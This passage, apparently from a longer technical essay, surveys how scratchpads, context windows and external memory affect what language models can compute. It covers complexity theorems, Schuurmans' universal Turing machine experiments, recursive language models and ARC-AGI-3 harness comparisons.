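TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where n is the length of the input, TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens. The right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The square appears because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, which makes t tokens cost a Turing machine about t² steps to imitate.

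| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Remainder of a sum after division by seven |
| About log n | Hardly any more | None known |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can do, and some more | Tracking the five cups |
| About n² | Includes finding out whether one point in a graph leads to another | Following chains of if-then statements |
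| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P | Solving systems of linear equations |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can do | Running any program |

Li and colleagues explain why a very short scratchpad adds so little. Suppose the model can write only 0s and 1s. A scratchpad of ten tokens then has 1,024 possible contents, and a wide circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one that matches what the model would have written. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about ten, so the circuit needs only a manageable number of gates to check every scratchpad of that length. A scratchpad of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, which is too many to check this way.

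The proof that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine shows how a scratchpad can replace rewritable memory. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move for one step, and the model never writes out the whole tape. To find the symbol under the head, the model adds up all the moves to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step.

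Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes 1 and moves right. It writes 0 in cell 1 and moves right again, then writes 1 in cell 2 and moves left. The moves add up to 1, so the head is back at cell 1. It last wrote there on the second step, when it wrote 0, so it now reads 0.

Comparing positions is the difficult part, because attention computes averages, not totals. After 12 tokens, a position of 6 appears as 6/12, and after 20 tokens as 6/20. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also keeping 1/12 and 1/20. The pairs (6/12, 1/12) and (6/20, 1/20) are both multiples of (6, 1), so they become identical when the transformer's usual normalisation step scales them to the same length.

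Li and colleagues give a different construction, in which a network that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each token is the output of one gate, and the network looks up the earlier outputs that the next gate needs. The position encodings store the circuit's wiring. The construction allows a different network for each input length, so the theorem doesn't describe one trained model that handles inputs of every size.

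Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that transformers can solve strictly more problems when given slightly more tokens, for example n^1.01 instead of n for an input of length n. Combining earlier theorems had only shown a difference between n and n⁹. To narrow the gap, they pad inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. If transformers could solve the same problems with n tokens as with n^1.01, padding would show that the same holds for n^1.01 and n^1.02, and so on up to n⁹, which the earlier theorems rule out. The proof doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but the theorem applies only to scratchpads at least as long as the input and doesn't identify any practical problem that needs the extra tokens.

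### Precision and input length

These results depend on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text length, which is just enough to give each position a distinct number (20 bits for a million tokens). Real models usually compute with 16 or 32 bits, however long the text is. According to Li and colleagues, a fixed number of bits limits a single pass to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Such a transformer can't determine in one pass whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

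A scratchpad also helps when precision is limited to a fixed number of bits, since the circuit construction by Li and colleagues needs no more than that. This gain doesn't depend on a conjecture, because theorists have proved that AC⁰ is weaker than P. Some early proofs of universality instead gave the network unlimited precision, which Kolaitis and Sengupta say researchers widely regard as unrealistic.

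Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise the network. In their model, attention divides its weight equally among the best matches and gives the other tokens none, whereas real attention gives every token at least a little. They also change the normalisation step slightly. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also imitate any Turing machine, given logarithmic precision and an unlimited scratchpad.

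The most important idealisation in all these theorems is that the model can read everything it has written, however long the text becomes. Real context windows have a fixed size, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

### Why a fixed window makes a finite automaton

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, starts from the point that a deterministic language model with a fixed window is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and no other memory. At each step, the automaton's state and input determine its next state. A language model is deterministic if the same text always produces the same next token. Each possible content of the window is one state, and the model moves to another state when it writes a token and the oldest one drops out.

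A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096 has 10^20,480 possible states, one for each way to fill the window. Because this number is finite, a model that keeps writing must eventually return to an earlier window, and from then on it repeats itself forever. There are also simple problems that no finite automaton can solve for inputs of every length, such as checking that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The number of brackets still open can be larger than any fixed memory can count.

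A language model with a fixed context window is a finite automaton. This is consistent with the theorems about scratchpads, because those theorems let the window grow with the problem. A laptop also has finite memory and is therefore a finite automaton, so the limit is not particular to language models. In practice, the window matters because large problems fill it long before the model runs out of states.

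### A language model as a processor

Schuurmans asked whether an existing model could run any program if it had a memory without a size limit. He used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, and did not change its weights. The model acts as the processor of a simple computer, and a dictionary that stores values under names acts as its memory. The prompts are the instructions. The harness repeats this cycle:

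1. It fetches the prompt stored in the dictionary under the name "op".
2. A parser fills in marked places in the prompt with values from the dictionary.
3. The model reads the prompt and replies.
4. The parser finds assignments in the reply, such as `name="value"`, and stores each value under its name. It also carries out additions such as `i+=1`.

The cycle ends when "op" contains the word "halt". The parser uses only simple pattern matching, which a finite automaton can do. Schuurmans restricted the parser this way so that it could not be the source of the system's universality.

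The program he ran on this computer is a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. It has only 15 states, called A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each state has its own prompt, which begins with worked examples of assignments and conditions. The prompt then gives the reply for a 0 and, in all states but one, a different reply for a 1. The memory stores the head's position under the name "i" and each tape cell under its number.

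Suppose that the machine is in state A at cell 5, and that cells 5 and 6 both contain 0. The next two cycles go like this:

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State | A | B |
| Cell and symbol read | Cell 5, 0 | Cell 6, 0 |
| Condition in the prompt | `0==1` | `0==1` |
| Model's reply | `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1` | `op="%[C]" %[i]="1" i+=1` |
| Change to the tape | Cell 5 stays 0 | Cell 6 becomes 1 |
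| Next state and cell | B, cell 6 | C, cell 7 |

In the first cycle, the parser looks up "i", finds 5, looks up cell 5, and puts the 0 it finds there into the condition. The prompt now contains one reply to give by default and another to give if 0 equals 1. Since 0 does not equal 1, the model copies out the first. The parser replaces `%[i]` with 5 and writes 0 in cell 5. It also replaces `%[B]` with the full prompt for state B, stores this under "op", and adds 1 to "i".

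In the second cycle, the parser finds the 0 in cell 6 and puts it into the prompt for B. The condition is false again, so the model copies the reply that writes 1 and moves on to C. The parser writes 1 in cell 6 and increases "i" to 7.

The prompt never includes the head's position. The model receives only the instructions for the current state and the symbol in the current cell, and it copies `%[i]` without being given the number this stands for. The 15 states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the randomness turned off, and the model gave the right reply each time.

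Those 29 checks are enough for a computation of any length. If the dictionary matches the tape before a cycle and the model's reply is correct, the dictionary also matches the tape afterwards. The same is then true of every later cycle. A deterministic model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so no new case can arise.

In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, the prompt contained the position of every disk, so almost every prompt was new and nobody could test them all beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues needed voting to keep the error rate down, while Schuurmans designed his task so that the model received only prompts he had already checked.

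The parser looks up addresses and updates the position, and the dictionary provides unlimited memory. The model only decides whether a condition such as `0==1` is true and copies one of two strings, which a table with 29 entries could do equally well. Even so, Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some of the models he tried could not do it, and he had to work on the wording of the prompts. He never got reliable answers to conditions that used "else", so all the prompts use only "if" and "then".

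### Universality without a dictionary

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, accept that the parser in the 2023 system did some of the computation. They replace the parser and the dictionary with one long string. The model reads a window of a few symbols at the start of the string, the harness adds the model's output to the end, and the window moves forward by one symbol.

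This works like a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963. A Lag system has a list of rules, each of which matches the first few symbols of a string. The system adds the matching rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. For example, the rule "ab → c" turns abd into bdc. A system that only copies each first symbol to the end turns abc into bca and then cab. Every symbol comes back to the front, so a machine that only moves forward can return to anything it has written.

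Schuurmans and colleagues translated the 15-state Turing machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each matching two symbols. They then found one system prompt that got Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly. Some rules must produce two symbols, because otherwise the string would never grow and the system would have only as much memory as its input.

They describe the model as unaided, and it is in the sense that no program looks up addresses or does arithmetic for it. But the string can be longer than the context window, so something outside the model has to store it, keep track of the model's place in it and add each new symbol to the end. By the usual definition, this storage is external memory in the form of a queue. People also normally run language models differently, with the model continuing from the text it has just read.

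*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, January 2026) repeated the proof for Llama 4, using a smaller system with 1,857 rules. Llama's weights are public, so other researchers can check the result, which they can no longer do for the version of Gemini used in an earlier proof. An automated search found the system prompt, which lists all the rules, by repeatedly giving a program the rules that the model had got wrong.

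Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks, whose weights were random. Such a network can't follow a written prompt, so they trained two other networks to find a code for the symbols, while keeping the random network fixed. The first turns each symbol into a list of numbers, and the second turns the random network's output back into a symbol. They tried three types of random network, including one based on attention, with 30 random starts for each. With 64 numbers per symbol, every run found a code that let the random network carry out all 1,857 rules.

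The training has moved from the network to the code, which consists of 16,000 numbers for 250 symbols, including one for stopping, all chosen so that the network applies the rules correctly. But the random network still has to combine symbols, because the code handles each one separately and the rules depend on pairs. The experiment shows that almost any sufficiently large network can be made to do this. It used small networks built for the experiment, not untrained copies of Llama.

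### What follows from universality

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that because a suitable prompt exists for any computation, a language model's failure at a task is in principle a failure to find the right prompt, not a limit of the model. They apply this argument to several studies critical of language models, including the one in which Kambhampati and colleagues say that language models can't plan.

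The argument is valid only in a narrow sense. Universality guarantees that some prompt and starting string would make the system run a planning program. But somebody has to write that program, and if a person does, the model deserves little credit for the plan. Researchers who ask whether a model can plan usually want to know whether it can produce a plan from a task description on its own, and the proofs don't address this.

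They also don't show that a model works reliably outside the cases that were checked. Schuurmans could test every prompt because there were only 29. Ordinary tasks constantly produce new prompts, and small error rates can ruin a long computation, as they did in the long puzzles.

Time is another limit, and no prompt can remove it. For an input of 10,000 tokens, a scratchpad of n² tokens is 100 million tokens long. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps will often be impractical. Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-complete, so no transformer can solve every case with a scratchpad of polynomial length unless P equals NP, which most theorists believe is false. The Lag system also slows each program, because the model has to go through the whole string to return to a symbol it has passed.

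Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that computing time limits what people can get from a model in practice. They suggest comparing models by their programmability, meaning how easily a user can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. On this view, training lets people direct a network in ordinary language but doesn't give it the ability to compute anything new. That seems right for systems with unlimited storage. But for a single forward pass, the weights determine which function the network computes, and training sets the weights.

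Universality can't measure intelligence if a network with random weights has it. The 15-state Turing machine is an even simpler example. Its table of rules fits on a postcard, and with enough tape it can run any program that a language model can.

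## Experiments that add or remove storage

To measure how much storage helps actual models, which the theorems about scratchpads don't show, researchers give a model somewhere to write, or take it away, and compare the results. An early example, the 2021 addition study by Nye and colleagues, changed storage, computation and teaching all at once. Later studies come closer to changing one of these at a time.

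### Holding digits and reversing them

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters standard tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while working on it. People can repeat a list of about seven digits, while the models repeated 50 with almost no mistakes. People can repeat about five digits in reverse order. When the models had to reverse 15 digits, the best succeeded 83% of the time and the worst never did.

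Both lists were in the context window, so lack of storage can't explain why the shorter one was harder. The models had trouble with the reversal. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* argues more generally that a context window largely removes the limits on holding information, but items can still interfere with one another while a model manipulates them.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, object that many of these tests don't measure working memory in a language model. They criticise, for example, the n-back test, in which the participant says whether the current letter matches the one n turns earlier. A person has to remember the earlier letters, but a model can look back at them in its input. The objection seems right, and it makes the scores more useful here, because they measure how well a model uses text already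 stored for it.

De Langis and colleagues gave language models a card-sorting test in which the participant has to work out from feedback whether to sort by number, colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. People usually get 70–80% right. All the models did well below that, even though the earlier feedback was in the conversation and the researchers also tried a prompt that spelled out a strategy. They conclude that the models lack flexibility and control over their attention, rather than memory. However, the models date from 2024, and the two reasoning models were small, with 8 billion parameters each, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

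### Why a fixed memory must fail

A transformer can access every token in its window, so its memory grows with the text. State space models, such as Mamba, instead keep a summary of fixed size and update it after each token, which makes them more efficient on long texts. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model with a fixed memory must eventually fail on any task whose range of likely answers keeps growing with the size of the problem.

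The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the summary holds 20 bits, so it has about a million possible states. If the model always writes the same token from the same state, its state at the start of the answer determines the whole answer, so it can give only about a million different answers. Two seven-digit numbers have about 18 million possible sums. Even if the model's million answers are the most common sums, it can be right on at most about 11% of random additions, and this share falls towards zero as the numbers get longer. Malach and colleagues extend the proof to models that choose tokens at random.

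A chain of thought of any length doesn't help, because the model has to compress what it has written into the same summary. A single tool call doesn't help either, because even if a calculator returned the correct sum, the model would have to hold all of it in the summary before copying it out.

Repeated access to an external memory removes the limit. The model can fetch one digit, write one digit and fetch the next, so it never has to hold the whole answer. Malach and colleagues prove that, given such a memory and suitable training data, a simple learning method can solve any task that a Turing machine can, on problems of any size. The external memory serves as the tape, as in the universality proofs, and the learner only has to memorise the next action for each combination of state and symbol. Once the training examples have covered nearly all the combinations that come up, longer problems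 contain almost no new ones.

The learning method in this proof matches strings, which is not how networks are usually trained. The training data also have to record a Turing machine solving the task, so somebody must already know how to solve it.

The negative result applies to any model whose memory doesn't grow with the text, including transformers that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. It doesn't apply to ordinary transformers until their context window is full.

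### From five digits to a thousand

Malach and colleagues then trained small networks to use an external memory. For arithmetic, the memory contains the problem and everything the network writes, apart from its commands. The network can place pointers in this text, move them one token left or right, and read the token at a pointer. To add 29 and 57, it learns to do this:

1. It moves one pointer to the last digit before the plus sign and another to the last digit before the equals sign.
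2. It reads 9 and 7, writes 6 and a carry of 1, and moves both pointers left. Then it reads 2 and 5, adds the carry and writes 8.
3. The digits of the answer are now in memory in reverse order. It moves a pointer back through them and copies out 86.

A Mamba network trained on numbers of up to five digits perfectly added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. The table gives the largest problems on which Mamba and Pythia, a transformer of similar size, each had some success.

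| Task | Largest problem in training | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 79% at 20 digits |
| Multiplying by a one- or two-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 12% at 14 digits |
| Working out a chain of true-or-false statements | 10 statements | 98% at 1,000 statements | 5% at 1,000 statements |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 49% at 12 disks | 100% at 8 disks |

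Pythia failed with the same memory and training examples, so external memory was not sufficient. The network must also keep working on text far longer than any it was trained on, which transformers often fail to do.

The researchers also trained Mamba to do addition either by giving the answer directly or by making one call to a calculator. With either method, it was perfect on five-digit numbers but could hardly add longer ones. The calculator did all the arithmetic, so computation helped little without a memory that the network could consult repeatedly. Mamba had not learned to copy longer numbers. The theorem does not explain this failure, because a network of this size should have ample room for a six-digit number.

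In another condition, Mamba was trained on the same written steps but had to produce the tool's replies itself, and it did badly even on five digits. This comparison is the best evidence for the value of storage, because the text was similar and only the source of the replies changed. However, the tool also kept track of the pointers, so it did a little more than store digits.

The Tower of Hanoi result is more modest. The 49% comes from the best of ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the other runs' results varied widely. The task is also much longer. A 12-disk solution takes over 385,000 tokens in this format, and a single wrong token counts as failure. If mistakes were independent, a network that succeeds half the time would make about one mistake per half a million tokens.

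In all these tasks, the training examples followed a correct method step by step, so the networks learned to carry out a method with an external memory rather than find one. Each task also needed its own examples. Malach and colleagues relaxed the requirement for step-by-step examples of a correct method by training larger networks partly on recordings of an existing coding agent. In their programming task, the networks had to pass a missing variable through a set of connected files. Pythia did better than Mamba on small sets. On sets larger than those in training, Mamba did better if its examples showed an agent that repeatedly ran the code and fixed a few files, but it failed if they showed an agent that printed every file once and then wrote all the changes.

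### Putting the prompt in a variable

Large commercial models can use external memory without such training. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave GPT-5 and an open model, Qwen3-Coder, a way to handle inputs much longer than their context windows. It works like this:

1. The harness saves the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only a short description, such as the length of the text and its opening words.
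2. The model writes code to inspect the text, for example by printing a few lines or searching for a name.
3. The harness runs the code and returns only the beginning of whatever it printed. The full results stay in variables.
4. The code can also pass pieces of the text to further calls of a language model, and can do so inside a loop. It saves the replies in variables.
5. The process ends when the code puts an answer in a variable called "Final". The answer can therefore be longer than the model's window.

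In one of the benchmarks, OOLONG, the model gets a long list of questions and has to label each by type, then answer a query about how many there are of each type. A program can loop over the list, use a smaller model to label each question, and count the labels, so the root model never has to read the whole list.

Zhang and colleagues compared this system with several others. CodeQA consists of questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG-Pairs needs an answer that takes nearly every pair of entries into account. These are the scores with GPT-5, whose window holds 272,000 tokens:

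| What GPT-5 could use | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| The prompt alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code and further calls, with the prompt in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Prompt in a variable and code, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| The same, plus further calls to a model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
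| Further calls that can make calls of their own | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

Moving the input into a variable accounts for nearly the whole gain on BrowseComp-Plus, where the input is many times larger than the context window, and on CodeQA, where some inputs fit but many don't. Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the input either in its prompt or in a file. With the file, its score rose from 12% to 62% on CodeQA and from 0% to 84% on BrowseComp-Plus. The agent and its tools were the same in both tests, so this is good evidence that the extra storage caused the improvement.

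Both versions of OOLONG fit in GPT-5's window. On the ordinary version, the variable and the code alone lowered the score, and adding further model calls raised it above the plain model's, probably because a program can count labels but can't judge what type of question a sentence is. On OOLONG-Pairs, code without further calls brought most of the improvement, probably because a program can loop over every pair. The variable mattered here even though the prompt fit in the window, because without it the model has to retype any text that it wants its code to process.

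The further calls went to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, so the gain did not come from using a better model. The typical run cost less than a single call to plain GPT-5, but the average was higher because a few runs went wrong.

The method also raised GPT-5.2's overall score on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark that is difficult because of long reasoning instead of long input, from 38.7% to 50.6%. But the score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. Adding hints about how to divide the problems raised the overall score to 65.6% and put every subject above GPT-5.2 alone, though some of that improvement came from the work of the people who wrote the hints.

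### Further calls or repeated attempts

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) repeated part of this work in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* and disagree about the value of further calls. They ran the system with and without these calls, then tried another way to use extra computation. They ran the model eight times on each task, kept the runs that gave the most common answer, and chose among those by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning.

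| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with further calls | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 without them | 65.2 | 89.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 without them, chosen from eight runs | 74.1 | 94.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder with further calls | 59.8 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder without them | 53.8 | 36.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder without them, chosen from eight runs | 59.0 | 50.1 | 45.9 |

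All six rows keep the prompt in a variable. Further calls slightly hurt GPT-5 on two of the three benchmarks, while choosing from eight runs helped both models on all three. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of the method's success. That seems right for these benchmarks, but they left out OOLONG-Pairs, where Zhang and colleagues had found a clear gain from further calls.

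The two studies also contradict each other in places. On CodeQA, further calls lowered Qwen3-Coder's score by ten points in the original study and raised it by six in Apple's. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so each difference is only a few questions. The gains from storage on BrowseComp-Plus are far too large to be explained by a few questions.

Extra model calls can therefore divide the input, so that each call reads a manageable piece, or repeat the same work, so that the system can choose among the answers. The million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment did both, with a separate call for each move and a vote on the result.

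### A second level of recursion

In the simplest recursive version, the further calls go to an ordinary language model. With a second level, each of those calls can have its own Python session and make more calls. Wang (2026) tested this in *Think, But Don't Overthink* with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The tasks were finding a single phrase in a long text and OOLONG with shorter inputs of at most 65,536 tokens.

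| | Phrase, DeepSeek | Phrase, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| One level | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Two levels | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

The second level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases and made the system much slower. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the phrase on its own, 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 with two. It didn't write more tokens at the second level, which suggests that much of the extra time was spent waiting for calls to run one after another. Zhang and colleagues say their own implementation also makes its calls in sequence, and that running them in parallel could save a lot of time.

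Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the drop in accuracy from 60% to 55% is a difference of one question. DeepSeek's apparent jump from 0% to 42.1% is not evidence that external storage helped it reason. According to the appendix, the model had found the answers without any recursion but gave them in long explanations, a format the scorer rejected.

The more reliable finding is that both models always found the phrase on their own and did worse with the added machinery. The inputs were short enough to read directly, so the models had little to gain from storage and more ways to go wrong. In one run with two levels, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. In another case, Kimi returned a Python print statement instead of an answer.

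Deeper recursion sometimes helps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs with one level of recursion and 76.0 with three. Qwen3-Coder's average got worse with depth, which they attribute to frequent syntax errors that spread through the nested calls. Recursion seems to help only when the task needs it and the model writes reliable code.

### The long puzzles with tools

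The same questions about credit arise in the long puzzles. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that models collapsed on Apple's puzzles because the tests allowed only text, and that the collapse doesn't reveal a limit on reasoning. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested this by giving models tools on the same four puzzles. They compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts in three set-ups:

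- In one, the model writes a program and a Python interpreter runs it.
- In another, the model writes a program in a Python-like form and then works out its output itself, with no interpreter.
- In the scratchpad version, the model solves the puzzle over several calls. Each call returns some of the moves and a note about the current state, and the harness passes the note to the next call. For a puzzle with 1,023 moves, the model might write 300 moves, then another 300, then the rest.

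This design is a sensible way to separate computation from storage, because without an interpreter the model must do all the computation itself, and the notes add only storage. Song and colleagues report that, with suitable tools, reasoning models consistently did better than ordinary ones and solved versions of River Crossing and Blocksworld that they previously could not. Both kinds of model still failed on some puzzles.

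The comparison supports the claim that reasoning training is useful when tools are available. It is weaker evidence that models can plan solutions to these puzzles, because a model with an interpreter may write a program it remembers or use the interpreter to do the search. The scratchpad prompts also contained human-written worked examples for each puzzle, which taught the model what to put in its notes.

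An interpreter can also raise scores while the model's reasoning gets worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that final-answer accuracy rose by up to 19.3 percentage points when models had an interpreter. But their written reasoning became shallower, and it became less coherent the more often they used the tool. The models tended to work on what the interpreter could calculate and neglect the rest of the argument.

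*The Deterministic Horizon* makes a stronger case for tools. It found that models became less accurate as their written reasoning grew longer in tasks that need an exact chain of steps, with a threshold at roughly 19 to 31 steps. That range can't be a general limit for current models, since the strongest ones in Cheng and Ling's sliding-puzzle tests wrote more than 60 correct moves in one answer. But the advice to hand exact, repetitive work to a program is still sound when one is available.

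Storage also doesn't correct bad inferences. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), models played a deduction game, some with a table for tracking which possibilities remained. The table improved play overall, and giving it to only a few players made the whole group's accusations more accurate. But GPT-4o-mini made incorrect deductions about as often with the table as without it.

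## Storage in agents that work for hours or days

An agent that ports a large program or plays a long game can fill its context window many times over, because every file it reads and every result it gets takes up space. The harness then has to remove some of the contents, and the agent can continue only if it can still find the important parts elsewhere.

### Working past the context window

Agents and their harnesses handle this in four main ways, and many systems combine them:

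- The harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. OpenAI calls this compaction. A cruder harness just discards the oldest messages.
- The agent writes notes to a file, and the harness puts the file back into the window later.
- The harness saves records of past events in a database and fetches the ones that look relevant to the current step.
- The agent uses the project itself as the record. In software work, the code, the failing tests and the history of changes show what remains to be done, so a fresh copy of the model can continue without the earlier conversation.

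An agent can't recover details that a short summary leaves out. Keeping full records avoids this, but the harness then has to find the right record. *HiMem* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long dialogues using both detailed records of past episodes and shorter notes. Removing the episode records lowered its scores sharply, especially on questions that combine several facts or depend on when things happened. Removing the notes lowered the scores less.

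### One fact, from discovery to use

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes some of the notes that Astra wrote for itself while playing. One note, `14+=(59,11)`, links an operation to the position of the control that performs it. The game has coloured mechanisms that change length, so the note apparently means that the control at (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 mechanism.

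The agent benefits from this fact on a later turn only if all of the following happen:

1. The agent tries the control and notices what changed on the board.
2. It writes the fact down. Otherwise the fact may disappear with the old messages, and the agent has to spend another action finding it again.
3. The note survives any summary. A summary could mention that a control exists but drop its coordinates.
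4. The harness puts the note in the window when the agent needs it.
5. The note is still true. On the next level, the control may be somewhere else.
6. The agent acts on the note.

Agents often fail at the last step, which is using the information they have retrieved. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 cases from its hardest tasks in which the text fetched for the agent contained the correct and most recent value. The agent acted on that value in 30 cases and ignored it in 25 (45%). With so few cases, the true rate of ignoring it could be anywhere from about a third to almost 60%. Better retrieval barely changed this rate. Some agents that had a clean transcript of everything also ignored up to half the facts in tasks that involved several. A test that checks only whether a memory system fetches the right record will therefore overstate how much the system helps.

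The same study planted outdated records in the agents' memories, which made one hybrid memory system perform clearly worse. Another system, which used a language model to decide what to save, saved bad records that a simpler version with fixed patterns had rejected. The harm to this second system could be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

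### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for Astra on its private games, one for each of two harnesses. The model and the games were the same in both. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, models can't run code in these tests unless the configuration specifies it.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

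| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely reported gap, 62.7% against 99.9%, is between the best runs from each harness, which used different levels of effort. When both harnesses use the same level, the gap is 36 to 81 points.

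The scores measure how many actions the model needs compared with people, not the share of games won. A model that forgets has to repeat its experiments, which lowers its score even if it wins in the end. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the Standard harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, though the model could still read a list of its past moves with brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages. ARC Prize's September post doesn't repeat these details, so some of them may have changed.

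### How much of the gap comes from storage

Storage probably explains most of the difference between the two harnesses' results, if it includes everything that the harness carries from one request to the next. Extra computation is a poor explanation, because in the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, about $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI had noticed something similar with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked out each game again on every turn unless storage let it read its earlier reasoning.

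But some of the gap may come from training. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, so the Standard harness both removes information and puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to rely on short notes might lose much less. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving Astra its earlier reasoning as ordinary notes, but they would need OpenAI's help, because the reasoning is hidden.

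In July, OpenAI turned on both features together, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while writing about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gave no separate score for either feature, so the scores also don't show which one mattered more.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort (the bottom row of the table) in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. If "none" switches off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had no reasoning to preserve, and the gap between the harnesses at that level must come from compaction or some other difference. The lack of private reasoning could also explain why Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no effort than with low effort, because it may have put its thinking into visible notes, which the harness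 keeps. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this result, and it runs each test only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

Scores also depend heavily on the model. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a larger difference than the one between Astra's two best scores. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense, so the newer model may have scored higher partly because it made better use of the same limited storage.

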